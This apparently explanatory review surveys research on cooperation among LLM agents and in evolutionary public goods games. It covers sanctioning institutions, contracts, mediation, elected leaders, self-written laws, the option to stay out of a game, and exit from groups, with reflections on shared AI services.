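| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
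| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The first four rows are ordinary models and the other five are reasoning models. Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model, and none of them free-rode. The reasoning models failed in different ways. o1-mini's contributions declined to zero, and its agents gradually left the sanctioning group. At low and medium settings, o3-mini kept contributing about half its tokens whatever the others did. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting fluctuated widely, but each comes from one run, while the other rows come from five runs each.

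The institution may not have produced the cooperation. GPT-4o-mini agents contributed about as much as DeepSeek-V3 agents but chose the sanctioning group far less often, so the GPT-4o-mini agents seem to have been willing to contribute with or without sanctions. At the medium setting, o3-mini always chose the sanctioning group but contributed little more than half.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify agents' explanations for their decisions. Agents appealed to the common good 63 percentage points more often in groups where cooperation grew than in groups where it collapsed. Agents in the collapsing groups more often cited equilibrium strategies and the gains from free-riding. The contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini persisted when the researchers changed the game's parameters and when they used a prompt that presented the game as a story.

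### Rewarding instead of punishing

Every model rewarded more than it punished, unlike the people in the original experiment. Punishment is much more powerful than reward in this game. With seven members, an agent that contributes all 20 tokens gets 4.6 of them back, so free-riding gains it 15.4. If each of the other six spends 1 token on punishing it, the free-rider loses 18, and they need to do this only when somebody free-rides. Rewards alone would make contributing worthwhile only if every agent spent about 15 tokens a round on the others, for as long as everyone kept contributing.

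A reward moves 1 token from one agent to another, so no tokens are lost, while a punishment costs the two agents a total of 4 tokens. GPT-4o agents contributed 5 tokens less than Llama-3.3-70B agents but earned slightly more per round (48.1 tokens compared with 46.8) because they hardly ever punished. Agents using o3-mini at its high setting averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

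A preference for rewards may work well among agents that are already inclined to contribute. It is unclear whether it could also restrain a determined free-rider, since groups made up of copies of one cooperative model never included one.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) removed the option to reward and ran twelve open-weight models, of up to 32 billion parameters, in groups of four for ten rounds. The multiplier was again 1.6, and each point spent on punishment again took 3 points from the target. The option to punish raises contributions in experiments with people, but here it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison, in one case by about half the endowment. The models that spent the most points on punishment saw the largest falls, while two Qwen3 models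 never punished anyone and their contributions stayed the same. This correlation does not show that more punishment caused larger falls, since agents may have punished more because contributions were falling.

### Do reasoning models still free-ride?

All the models in the institution-choice experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, and there seems to be no direct rerun with 2026 models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o in four social dilemmas, including a three-player public goods game. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, all the recent models defected almost every time, including the two that were not reasoning models.

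Recent reasoning models still free-ride, but no longer more than ordinary models do. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text from reasoning models, which may have spread free-riding to ordinary models.

The difference in instructions may explain just as much. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points in one-round games, and GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in their public goods game. In the institution-choice game, where the prompt gave no goal and the same agents met for 15 rounds, GPT-4o never free-rode. Some of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested were similarly sensitive to instructions like those Tewolde and colleagues gave.

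When Bin Tareaf asked Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before acting, its cooperation rate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell by 99 percentage points. But reasoning helps an agent pursue a goal in the game it faces, so a model that reasons well has less incentive to defect if the game rewards cooperation.

### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues tested this by keeping the models and the dilemmas the same and changing the rules around them. They compared four mechanisms:

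- With repetition, the same agents play again with a probability of 80% after each round, and can respond to what the others did in the last three rounds.
- With reputation, agents meet new partners each round and see a record of their past behaviour. A fuller version also shows how those partners' own partners had behaved.
- With mediation, an agent may let a third party act for it. Everyone knows in advance what the mediator will do, depending on who has delegated.
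- With contracts, agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts, then voted on which to use.

In the five-agent game, a mediator could contribute on behalf of all five agents if they all delegate to it, and contribute nothing otherwise. An agent that refuses to delegate would then get 10 tokens instead of 30. A contract could instead require any defector to pay 5 tokens to the others. A lone defector would end with 29 tokens, less than the 30 it gets by contributing. The payment would stay within the group, whereas four peer punishers destroy 16 tokens to make defection unprofitable.

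In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation among selfish agents, although for reputation the proof for the strongest kind of equilibrium needs the fuller version. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of them, so Tewolde and colleagues measured the payoffs the models actually achieved, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. They then applied replicator dynamics to the mix of models.

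| Mechanism | Average of all models | After selection among models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.23 | – |
| Simple reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed the models that played badly, and the remaining models almost always cooperated. Selection on individual payoffs therefore favored cooperation once the rules made cooperation profitable.

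Reputation did surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that it may matter how easily an agent can work out what a mechanism means for its decision. A contract states the new payoffs outright, whereas a history of past games has to be interpreted, and showing the models more of it made the results worse. He also warns against applying the ranking to whole families of mechanisms, since the study tried only one or two versions of each. A reputation system in which agents first agreed on what counts as good behaviour might do much better.

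The contracts also had a large advantage over the punishment fund, because the software carried out every payment automatically and at no charge. Outside the laboratory, someone has to detect violations and collect the money.

### Electing a leader

Leadership is a looser kind of institution, because a leader can guide a group without the power to sanction. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had eight agents harvest a shared stock for up to six cycles. Before each harvest, four candidates proposed policies and the other agents elected one of them. Everyone received the winner's policy as guidance, but each agent decided privately how much to take. Afterwards the leader, who alone saw the true harvest figures, reported on them and opened a discussion.

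The candidates' personas ranged from altruistic (putting the group's reward first) to competitive (trying to earn more than the others). Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elections harvested 55% more in total than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long. They also harvested 17% more than groups with a permanent leader. Voters mostly chose candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often got no votes.

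A permanent leader could nevertheless do better than an elected one. When the agents ran on GPT-4o and were told to be truthful, groups with elections harvested 179 units on average. Groups under a permanent leader who cared about both its own reward and the group's harvested 221, while those under a permanent competitive leader harvested 101 and usually collapsed after one cycle. Elections mainly protected groups from keeping a bad leader. They worked better in groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4.1, where one kind of elected group outperformed all the groups with permanent leaders.

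The comparison with leaderless groups is harder to interpret because the four candidates also harvested, and their personas affected how much they took. Leaderless groups consisted entirely of agents with neutral personas, so adding elections changed the group's membership as well as how it made decisions. Harvests were also more unequal in elected groups than under a well-disposed permanent leader, because competitive candidates took far more than their share even when they lost.

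### Agents that write their own laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each needed 7 fish a round to survive. After each harvest, any agent could propose a law, written as a short computer program. The software tested the law on a copy of the fishery and showed voters its effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member.

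This arrangement resembles a sanctioning fund in that nobody has to decide case by case whether to punish an offence. But the agents have to agree on the law, and how well they did so depended on how much there was to share.

Rehm ran eight models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each under three conditions. When the fishery could easily feed everyone, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without starvation rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them, though the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the catch was only just enough, the share was 5% with or without laws. When the sustainable catch fell to 28 fish, enough for four agents but not for five, almost every group failed with or without laws.

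The agents often proposed laws that would have reduced the demand for fish, then voted them down. Across all three conditions, proposals to expel a named member passed 1.6% of the time, compared with 35% for limits on catches. Rehm then took one law from the simulations and varied only when it would take effect. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove at once, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody. Most voters in the deferred version mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they had not overlooked it.

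Three changes to the scarce condition help explain why most groups failed. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because agents could share it out and keep all five members alive. Allowing agents to reason at length also raised the rate to 27.5%, but every successful group in that version had reduced its membership. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised it to 15%, which was not a statistically significant increase. That agent also passed far fewer laws than the groups that reasoned at length, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of dictatorship itself.

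Reasoning helped in the fishery, whereas in the institution-choice game it was associated with free-riding. The reasoning agents in the fishery proposed and passed more laws, and no agent could ignore a law once it had passed.

### Testing a model together with its institution

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that safety researchers should evaluate a model inside an institution, since agents that each behave well alone can still produce a harmful result together. The paper concentrates on sanctions because they give an institution's rules consequences, but it does not call for more punishment. It distinguishes a sanction from the arrangements that make it understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. It proposes that researchers vary those arrangements along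 with the models, the resources and the make-up of the groups. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes a similar programme that places matched populations of agents under different institutions.

CoopEval's results give this argument some support. On average, the models did better with contracts than with mediation, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.86 with mediation and 0.56 with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues found that it could be too generous with contracts. Testing that model under only one mechanism would give a developer a misleading idea of how it behaves under the other. A model's payoff also depends on the mix of other agents. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, but the second-lowest once selection had changed their proportions.

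The practical objection is that the number of combinations grows very quickly. CoopEval needed more than 50,000 decisions to cover six models, and it ran most combinations only three times. The results of even a thorough test may not hold for a slightly different prompt. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order of the two actions in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, with the rules and payoffs unchanged.

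## Staying out of the game

In the models so far, an agent may choose how much to contribute, whom to punish or which rules to live under, but it can't decline to play. An AI assistant often can. If other assistants overload a shared online service, it could work from a stored copy of the data or do a simpler version of its task that doesn't need the service. Game theorists call an agent that stays out and takes a small fixed payoff a loner.

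In *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) added loners to the public goods game and found that cooperators and defectors could then coexist, even if the agents are anonymous, have no memory and never meet again. Punishment and reputation, by contrast, require somebody to find out who defected.

### The optional public goods game

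From time to time, N randomly chosen agents receive an offer to play. Loners decline it and get a fixed payoff σ. The remaining S agents play and divide the multiplied pot among themselves. Each agent chooses its strategy before the group forms, so no agent joins because the group looks promising. If only one agent wants to play, the game doesn't take place and that agent also gets σ.

With a contribution of 1, a multiplier of r and n_c contributors among the S participants, the payoffs are:

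- loner: σ
- defector: r × n_c / S
- cooperator: r × n_c / S − 1

In the running example, a loner ends with 20 tokens when σ = 1, halfway between the 10 tokens each agent has when everyone defects and the 30 it has when everyone contributes.

Loners matter because they make the groups smaller. With a multiplier of 3, the return on a contribution depends on how many agents share it:

| Participants | Return to the contributor per token | Effect of contributing 10 tokens on its own payoff |
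|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | −4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | +5 |

In a pair, an agent gains 5 tokens by contributing whatever its partner does, so the social dilemma has disappeared.

### Round the cycle

When nearly everyone contributes, a rare defector earns more than anyone else, as in the compulsory game, so others copy it and defection spreads.

Once nearly everyone defects, each defector gets 10 tokens. An agent can't do better by contributing, but a loner, who stays out of the game, still gets 20. Agents therefore start to copy the loners and leave the game.

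When most agents are loners, the few that still want to play usually find one partner or none. Two contributors who meet get 30 tokens each, and two defectors get 10 each. In a mixed pair, the contributor gets 15 and the defector 25. If half of the willing players contribute and pairs form at random, contributors average 22.5 tokens and defectors 17.5. Contributors do better on average, even though they do worse in every mixed pair, because a contributor's pair always contains at least one contributor. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Since contributors earn more than the loners' 20 tokens, agents return to the game as contributors. The groups then grow, defection becomes profitable again, and the cycle restarts.

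Hauert and colleagues derived formulas that show when contributors earn more than defectors. In the running example, this happens once loners make up more than about 46% of the population. At that threshold, a participant's group has just over three members on average, close to the size at which a contribution breaks even.

The cycle requires the loner's payoff to lie between what agents get when all defect and what they get when all contribute, which are 10 and 30 tokens in the example. If loners got less than 10, nobody would leave a group of defectors, and if they got more than 30, nobody would join even a group of contributors. The multiplier also has to exceed 2 for the strategies to coexist. With a lower multiplier, contributing reduces an agent's own payoff even in a pair, and the population consists mostly of loners, with brief bursts of cooperation.

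How the shares change over time depends on how agents revise their strategies. Under the replicator equation, the shares circle endlessly around a mixture, which in the running example is 46% loners, 27% cooperators and 27% defectors. If agents switch to whatever strategy is currently best, the shares gradually settle at that mixture.

### Cooperation without much profit

Cooperation never disappears for good in this model, but averaged over the cycle, each strategy earns exactly the loner's payoff. In the running example that is 20 tokens, twice what agents get when they are stuck in universal defection but no more than they would have had without the game. The title of the 2002 paper refers to this result through Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

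Hauert and colleagues also placed the agents on a grid, where they played with and imitated only their neighbours. When the payoff for staying out, σ, was 1, cooperators survived in the optional game whenever the multiplier exceeded 2, compared with about 3.9 in the compulsory game. But when the multiplier was low, the average payoff in the optional game fell below σ, so the population would have been better off without the game.

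*Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2003) tested the cycle on 280 students in 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, six members of a group could either take €1.25 for staying out or join a game in which they contributed €1.25 or nothing, and contributions were multiplied by 3.6. For the first seven rounds, the researchers showed the students invented decisions that made one strategy appear to dominate. In the eighth round, the most common strategy was the one the model predicted: defecting when cooperators had appeared to dominate, staying out when defectors had, and cooperating when loners had.

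The researchers displayed only real decisions in the remaining 50 rounds, and the leading strategy changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite one. Students chose to stay out in about 33% of decisions, below the predicted minimum of 42%. Among those who joined, 43% contributed, somewhat more than the predicted 38%. Contributors earned €1.32 per round and defectors €1.46, so both did only slightly better than the loners. The experiment doesn't show whether the students were imitating high earners or working out what would pay in the next round, since both would produce the same sequence.

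### Higher returns and larger groups

Stock, Valverde and colleagues (2024), in *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups in the Optional Public Goods*, mapped what happens at other multipliers, which they call the reward, and other group sizes. They kept σ at 1 and started with equal numbers of all three strategies. In a population of 10,000 with groups of up to five and little randomness in imitation, they found four different outcomes:

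| Multiplier | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Everyone becomes a loner |
| 2.5 | All three strategies coexist with small fluctuations |
| 3.5 | Large cycles |
| 6.0 | Everyone cooperates |

Everyone cooperates at a multiplier of 6 because contributors then get back at least what they put in, even in a full group. The multiplier needed for cooperation is similar without loners. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for compulsory games under weak selection that puts the threshold at about 5.2 for groups of five in a population of 100. Loners therefore make a difference mainly at multipliers between 2 and the group size.

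In that range the cycles are often temporary. With more randomness in imitation, three runs at a multiplier of 3.5 swung widely until everyone defected. With groups of up to eight drawn from about 4,000 agents, every run ended with a single strategy, and near a multiplier of 3 each of the three strategies was about equally likely to be the one left. Stock and colleagues' model has no mutation, so a strategy that has died out can't come back. Developers of AI agents would probably reintroduce it sooner or later, and a population stuck in defection could escape once someone released an agent that stays out of the game.

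Cooperators were the most likely to take over when the multiplier was just above 2. Stock and colleagues' payoff formula makes no exception for a lone participant. Taken literally, the formula gives a single contributor the whole multiplied pot, which is 30 tokens in the running example, while Hauert and colleagues would give that contributor the loner's 20. This difference may explain some of the cooperators' success at low multipliers.

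### How loners help punishers

Punishers struggle to become established among defectors. In *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007), Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues combined punishment with the option to stay out of the game, and found that the loners who take this option allow punishers to become established.

They simulated 100 agents in groups of up to five, with a multiplier of 3 and σ = 1. A punisher contributes 10 tokens, then pays 3 tokens for each defector in its group to take 10 from that defector. Mutations are so rare that a new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The whole population therefore nearly always uses one strategy, and the results show the share of time each strategy prevails. The last column is the average payoff that these shares imply.

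| Rules | Punishers | Non-punishing cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 10 |
| Optional, no punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% | 23 |
| Optional, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 28 |
| Optional, punishers also fine loners | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% | 26 |

In the compulsory game, a population of punishers keeps defectors out, but contributors who don't punish can replace the punishers by chance, with probability 0.01 for each new mutant. Defectors then invade, and the population can't recover because a single punisher among four defectors ends with −6 tokens, while each defector has 6.

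In the optional game, loners replace the defectors. A punisher among loners has nobody to punish, so it does as well as any other contributor. Either kind of contributor takes over from the loners with probability 0.07. If the non-punishing cooperators win, defectors soon invade and the cycle repeats, which gives punishers another chance to take over. If the punishers win, they stay for a long time, longer than any other type, because only chance can remove them.

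The last row of the table shows that punishers do worse if they also fine agents that refuse to take part. Such fines protect punishers once they are common, but a rare punisher loses payoff by fining all the loners around it, so it can no longer get started without a loss, which is what made the route work. Hauert and colleagues also let punishers fine contributors who didn't punish, which made little difference. Those contributors can be identified only when somebody defects, and with rare mutations, punishers, non-punishing contributors and defectors seldom meet.

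The finding that the compulsory game always ends in defection also depends on mutations being rare. According to EvoLudo, a website of interactive tutorials on evolutionary games, moderate mutation rates can produce high cooperation even in compulsory games. Hauert and colleagues attribute this to the effect described earlier, in which occasional defections keep punishers active. Populations of AI agents may well have moderate mutation rates if developers constantly release new variants. The option to stay out would then matter less than the table suggests.

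### Punishment by agents outside the game

The 2007 model allows only contributors to punish, and only against defectors. In *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, Rand and Nowak (2011) removed this restriction. An agent can contribute, defect or stay out, and it can independently punish or spare each of those three groups, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. With all 24 available, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment over a wide range of conditions. They concluded that agents punish mostly to protect themselves against competitors, and their experiments with people were consistent with the model.

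Most of the antisocial punishers in the model are loners, and they stop agents who stay out from switching to contributing. Suppose two contributors play while three loners stay out and punish both, at the 2007 model's rates. Each contributor earns 30 tokens and loses them all, while each loner spends 6 and still has 14. The other agents have no reason to copy the contributors, so cooperation can't restart.

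García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, replied that this result depends on loners being able to punish or be punished. Without that, nine strategies remain, one for loners and eight for participants, who can still punish cooperators. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, compared the versions with 4, 9 and 24 strategies. When selection was strong, the level of cooperation was the same with nine strategies as with the original four, and it collapsed only with the full 24.

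The dispute is therefore about who can punish whom. García and Traulsen argue that if the game represents a group hunt, people who stayed at home can't see who pulled their weight and so can't punish anyone for it, though in another setting they might be able to. They argue that a modeller should derive the number of strategies from a description of the interaction instead of picking the strategies by hand, and don't claim that nine is always the right number. Leaving loners out of the punishment also doesn't make antisocial punishment harmless in general. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019), groups can develop coordinated punishment even with every antisocial strategy available, but antisocial and opportunistic agents limit how stable the resulting institutions are.

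Evidence from people supports neither side completely. Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023) had a diverse set of participants play optional and compulsory public goods games, with and without punishment. Loners did little of the antisocial punishing, which came mostly from low contributors, and this counts against Rand and Nowak's mechanism. But punishment was more effective in the compulsory games, the opposite of what the 2007 model might suggest. The conflict is less direct than it looks, because that model explains how punishers spread from almost nothing over a very long time. People arrive at an experiment already willing to punish, so punishment doesn't need loners to become established.

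In *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, Topaz (2026) studies a political version of the outsider who interferes. Defenders of democratic institutions confront those who break the norms. A third group leaves the norm-breakers alone and penalises the defenders for causing conflict. Defenders would win a direct contest with norm-breakers, but they receive lower payoffs than the third group even when there are no norm-breakers to confront. The third group therefore grows as defenders decline, and norm-breakers return once defenders are scarce. If the third group can also spread among norm-breakers, the two groups can reach a stable mix with no defenders.

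Cooperators can displace ordinary loners, but Topaz's defenders can't displace the third group. Topaz acknowledges that the evidence that people tolerate norm-breakers and the evidence that they dislike confrontation come from separate studies. The model assumes that the same people do both, but nobody has directly tested this.

### Private solutions and benefits that nobody can escape

In the optional game, contributors lose nothing by waiting until a partner turns up. A contributor who has to start the work alone is much worse off. Takesue (2025), in *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions*, examines this case in a two-player prisoner's dilemma with a third choice, in which an agent solves the problem only for itself. Some people do this when they respond to climate change by moving to a less exposed place.

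Each agent whose problem is solved gains b. Two cooperators give up c each, but a cooperator whose partner doesn't help gives up 2c. An agent with an individual solution gives up c_I, which is between c and 2c, and the solution works whatever the partner does. With b = 1.9, c = 1 and c_I = 1.4, two cooperators get 0.9 each and an agent with an individual solution always gets 0.5. A cooperator paired with such an agent gets −0.1.

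The individual solution beats defection, as staying out does in the loner game, but rare cooperators can't then replace the individual solution. In a well-mixed population, the only stable outcome is that every agent solves the problem for itself. Placing the agents on a grid helped a little. Takesue found at most 23% cooperation at b = 1.9. More favourable payoffs could lead to full cooperation, but even very rare mutations often destroyed it. A few mutant defectors got into the clusters of cooperators, and individual solutions then spread.

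Cooperation has a better chance if solving the problem alone is worthwhile when nobody else will. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers who would each rather dig alone than stay stuck. Takesue (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in a three-strategy game combining snowdrift and stag hunt*, finds that universal reliance on individual solutions is still stable, but a mixture of cooperators and defectors is stable too if

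(b − c) × (c_I − c) > c²

With b = 3.6 and c = 1, the condition holds if the individual solution costs 1.6, and about 62% of the agents in the mixture then cooperate. If the individual solution costs 1.2, the condition fails and all the agents end up with individual solutions. An individual solution that costs only slightly more than cooperating can therefore eliminate cooperation, even though all the agents would be better off working together.

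Loners can also fail to revive cooperation if agents that leave still receive the benefit. Suppose the pot in the running example is always divided by five because agents outside the game also receive a share. A contributed token then returns 0.6 to its contributor, even if everyone else has left. Contributing never becomes profitable, so the cycle stops before its last step. Hauert and colleagues mention the climate as a case where nobody can opt out, so participation is effectively compulsory.

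### Which assumptions fit software agents

The least certain assumption is that agents who leave the game get a safe payoff. An assistant may have one if it can run the task on its own hardware and its user accepts a poorer or slower result. But assistants that abandon one service may all turn to the same alternative and overload it too. In the running example, contributing becomes more profitable than defecting only after 46% of the agents have left, so the alternative must still be worth more than 10 tokens with that many agents using it. If its value drops below 10 tokens sooner, agents stop leaving while the groups are still too large for contributors to recover.

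An operator could provide the safe payoff itself, for instance by reserving a small amount of separate capacity for each assistant that stays out of the shared pool. It would need to choose the amount carefully, because the loner's payoff is also everyone's long-run average payoff in the basic cycle, and too large a reserve would keep agents out of a pool that works well.

An assistant may gain more from restraint in a smaller group, depending on the service. If five assistants share a fixed capacity, one assistant's restraint speeds up all five. If three leave, only two share the benefit, and the one that held back gets a larger part of it, much as in the model's shrinking group. This doesn't apply when assistants share something they can't leave, such as a website operator's willingness to admit automated visitors at all.

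Software makes it fairly easy to keep loners out of the punishment. A platform can give only current participants access to the records and the means to impose fines, which would satisfy García and Traulsen's condition. But loners may find other channels. An agent that doesn't use a service might still be able to flood it with requests or file false complaints about its users.

The models also assume that agents commit to a strategy before they know who else will play, but software agents may be able to check first. An assistant could join and contribute only when few others are present, which would help cooperators, but a defector could use the same information to find groups full of contributors. García and Traulsen point out that developers of commercial agents are unlikely to disclose exactly how they work, so nobody can list every possible strategy. In the optional game, cooperation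 lasted when the list had 9 strategies but collapsed when it had 24.

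## Leaving for another group, and being expelled

An agent that leaves a group may join another and keep playing there instead of becoming a loner, as an AI assistant can when several services do the same job. This kind of exit can support a cooperation norm by letting contributors get away from defectors, but it can also weaken the norm by letting defectors escape fines.

### How exit limits a fine

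A lone defector in the five-agent game gains 4 tokens, so any fine above 4 deters it, provided that it has to pay. Now suppose it can leave after collecting its share of the pot but before anyone fines it. Leaving has an exit cost, which is everything the agent loses by going, including the future value of its membership. A self-interested defector compares the two losses and accepts the smaller one, so defection is unprofitable only if

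min(fine, exit cost) > 4

Both numbers have to exceed 4 tokens. A contributor ends the round with 30, and a defector ends with the following:

| Fine | Exit cost | What the defector does | What it ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | Pays | 22 |
| 3 | 40 | Pays | 31 |
| 12 | 3 | Leaves | 31 |
| 100 | 3 | Leaves | 31 |

The last two rows show that heavier fines can't make up for a low exit cost. If the group notices only half of all defections, and a defector leaves only when caught, the fine and the exit cost both have to exceed 8.

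The exit cost depends mostly on where the agent can go next. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability 0.8, so an agent has four more rounds on average. If it becomes a loner, it earns 20 tokens a round instead of 30, and its exit cost is 40 tokens. If another group of contributors takes it in at once and it contributes there, its exit cost is zero. If it defects in the new group too and moves on every round, it earns 34 tokens a round, so it gains 16 tokens by leaving.

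Even a short search for a new group can make such roving unprofitable. An agent that searches for k rounds after each defection, and keeps its 10 tokens in each of them, averages (34 + 10k)/(1 + k) tokens a round. This falls below 30 once k is greater than 0.2, which is one round of searching for every five moves. If each group takes three rounds to respond to a defector, the search has to be three times as long.

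Information about newcomers has a similar effect. Suppose other groups turn away agents they know have defected, and those agents get only 10 tokens a round from then on. A recognised defector loses 20 tokens in each of the four rounds it expects, or 80 in all. A 5% chance of recognition then cancels the gain of 4 tokens, whether the agent plans to reform or to keep defecting. An innocent agent that other groups mistake for a defector loses the same 80 tokens.

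### Walking away from defectors

Contributors can use the same freedom. Suppose 100 cooperators and 100 defectors pair up at random in the prisoner's dilemma with 10 tokens each and a factor of 1.5, and the cooperators leave any partner that defects. In the first round the cooperators average 11.25 tokens and the defectors 13.75. Half of the cooperators have met each other and stay together, while the rest return to the pool to find new partners. If the defectors stay with each other, the cooperators average 13.1 tokens in the second round and the defectors 11.9. If the defectors also leave each other to look for cooperators, the two averages are equal in the second round, and the cooperators average more from the third round on.

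The cooperators in this example can't recognise a defector in advance. They respond only to what has happened to them, and those responses produce the sorting. Biologists use the term assortment for the degree to which cooperators end up grouped with other cooperators.

Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, describes how she arrived at the Walk Away strategy, which she published in 2004. It adapts a rule for foraging animals, which is to stay if things are good and otherwise leave. In her simulations of a spatial prisoner's dilemma, cooperators that walked away after a defection did better than every other strategy she included, including tit-for-tat, which stays with its partner and copies the partner's last move.

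In *The option to leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2010) let agents use any rule that responds to a partner's last action. Their populations ended up either without cooperation or with a lasting mixture of defectors and "Out-for-Tat" agents, which start by cooperating and leave if their partner defects. The outcome depended mainly on how long agents could expect to live. Tit-for-tat survived only in small numbers. Izquierdo and colleagues later removed other mechanisms that can support cooperation by themselves, and found that the option to leave was sufficient if agents lived long enough.

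The mixture persists because defectors do best when they are rare. A single defector among 199 cooperators that walk away exploits a new partner in almost every round and collects 17.5 tokens each time. Once defectors are common, they make up most of the pool and mainly meet each other.

### Moving from victim to victim

Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar (1993), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Mobile Organisms*, reached the opposite conclusion about a similar situation. They argued that mobility restricts cooperation because free-riders can exploit one partner after another, and that cooperators need a further defence, such as suspicion towards strangers. But Aktipis points out that in both models, defectors do better than cooperators only when finding a new partner is easy. The models differ mostly in how cooperators use their mobility. In hers, they use it to respond to a bad partner.

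*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) combines both effects in one model. Pairs of agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, each pair has a fixed probability of being separated, and either agent may also choose to leave. Agents know nothing about a new partner's past.

Under these rules, a population can't be stable if every agent cooperates from the first round of each partnership. In the example above, its members earn 15 tokens a round, while a mutant that defects and leaves at once earns 17.5. Agents can protect themselves by defecting at the start of every partnership and cooperating only afterwards. Graser and colleagues call this opening period a trust-building phase. Suppose a pair stays together with probability 0.8 after each round if nobody leaves. Agents that defect in the first round and then cooperate average 14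 tokens a round. A mutant that defects in the first two rounds and then leaves averages 13.3, so one round of trust-building is enough. If the probability is below 0.5, partnerships are so short that the phase has to be longer.

The option to leave thus rules out full cooperation from the start and makes every new partnership begin badly. Graser and colleagues nevertheless found that it raised cooperation overall. They simulated populations of 100 agents with a very rich set of strategies, over a wide range of benefits and expected partnership lengths. Averaged over that range, cooperation was 42% higher when agents could leave, and it was not lower for any combination of benefit and length. They warn against reading much into the exact figure, since it depends on the range of benefits they simulated.

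To explain the result, they compared leaving a partner that defects after the trust-building phase with staying and defecting against it for as long as the partnership lasts. While defectors are rare, staying and retaliating suppresses them better because it ties each defector to a partner that no longer cooperates, whereas leaving frees the defector to exploit another agent. As defectors become more common, leaving works better because abandoned defectors mostly meet each other. In direct competition, agents that left did better than agents that retaliated wherever cooperation survived.

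Leaving gives a population another way to escape universal defection. Agents that defect and leave earn the same as agents that defect and stay, so they can become common by chance. A mutant can then spread if it defects, stays, and then cooperates with any partner that has also stayed. But no cooperative population in the model is permanent. While nobody defects, agents that have lost the ability to leave do as well as the others and can become more common by chance, just as contributors that don't punish can replace punishers.

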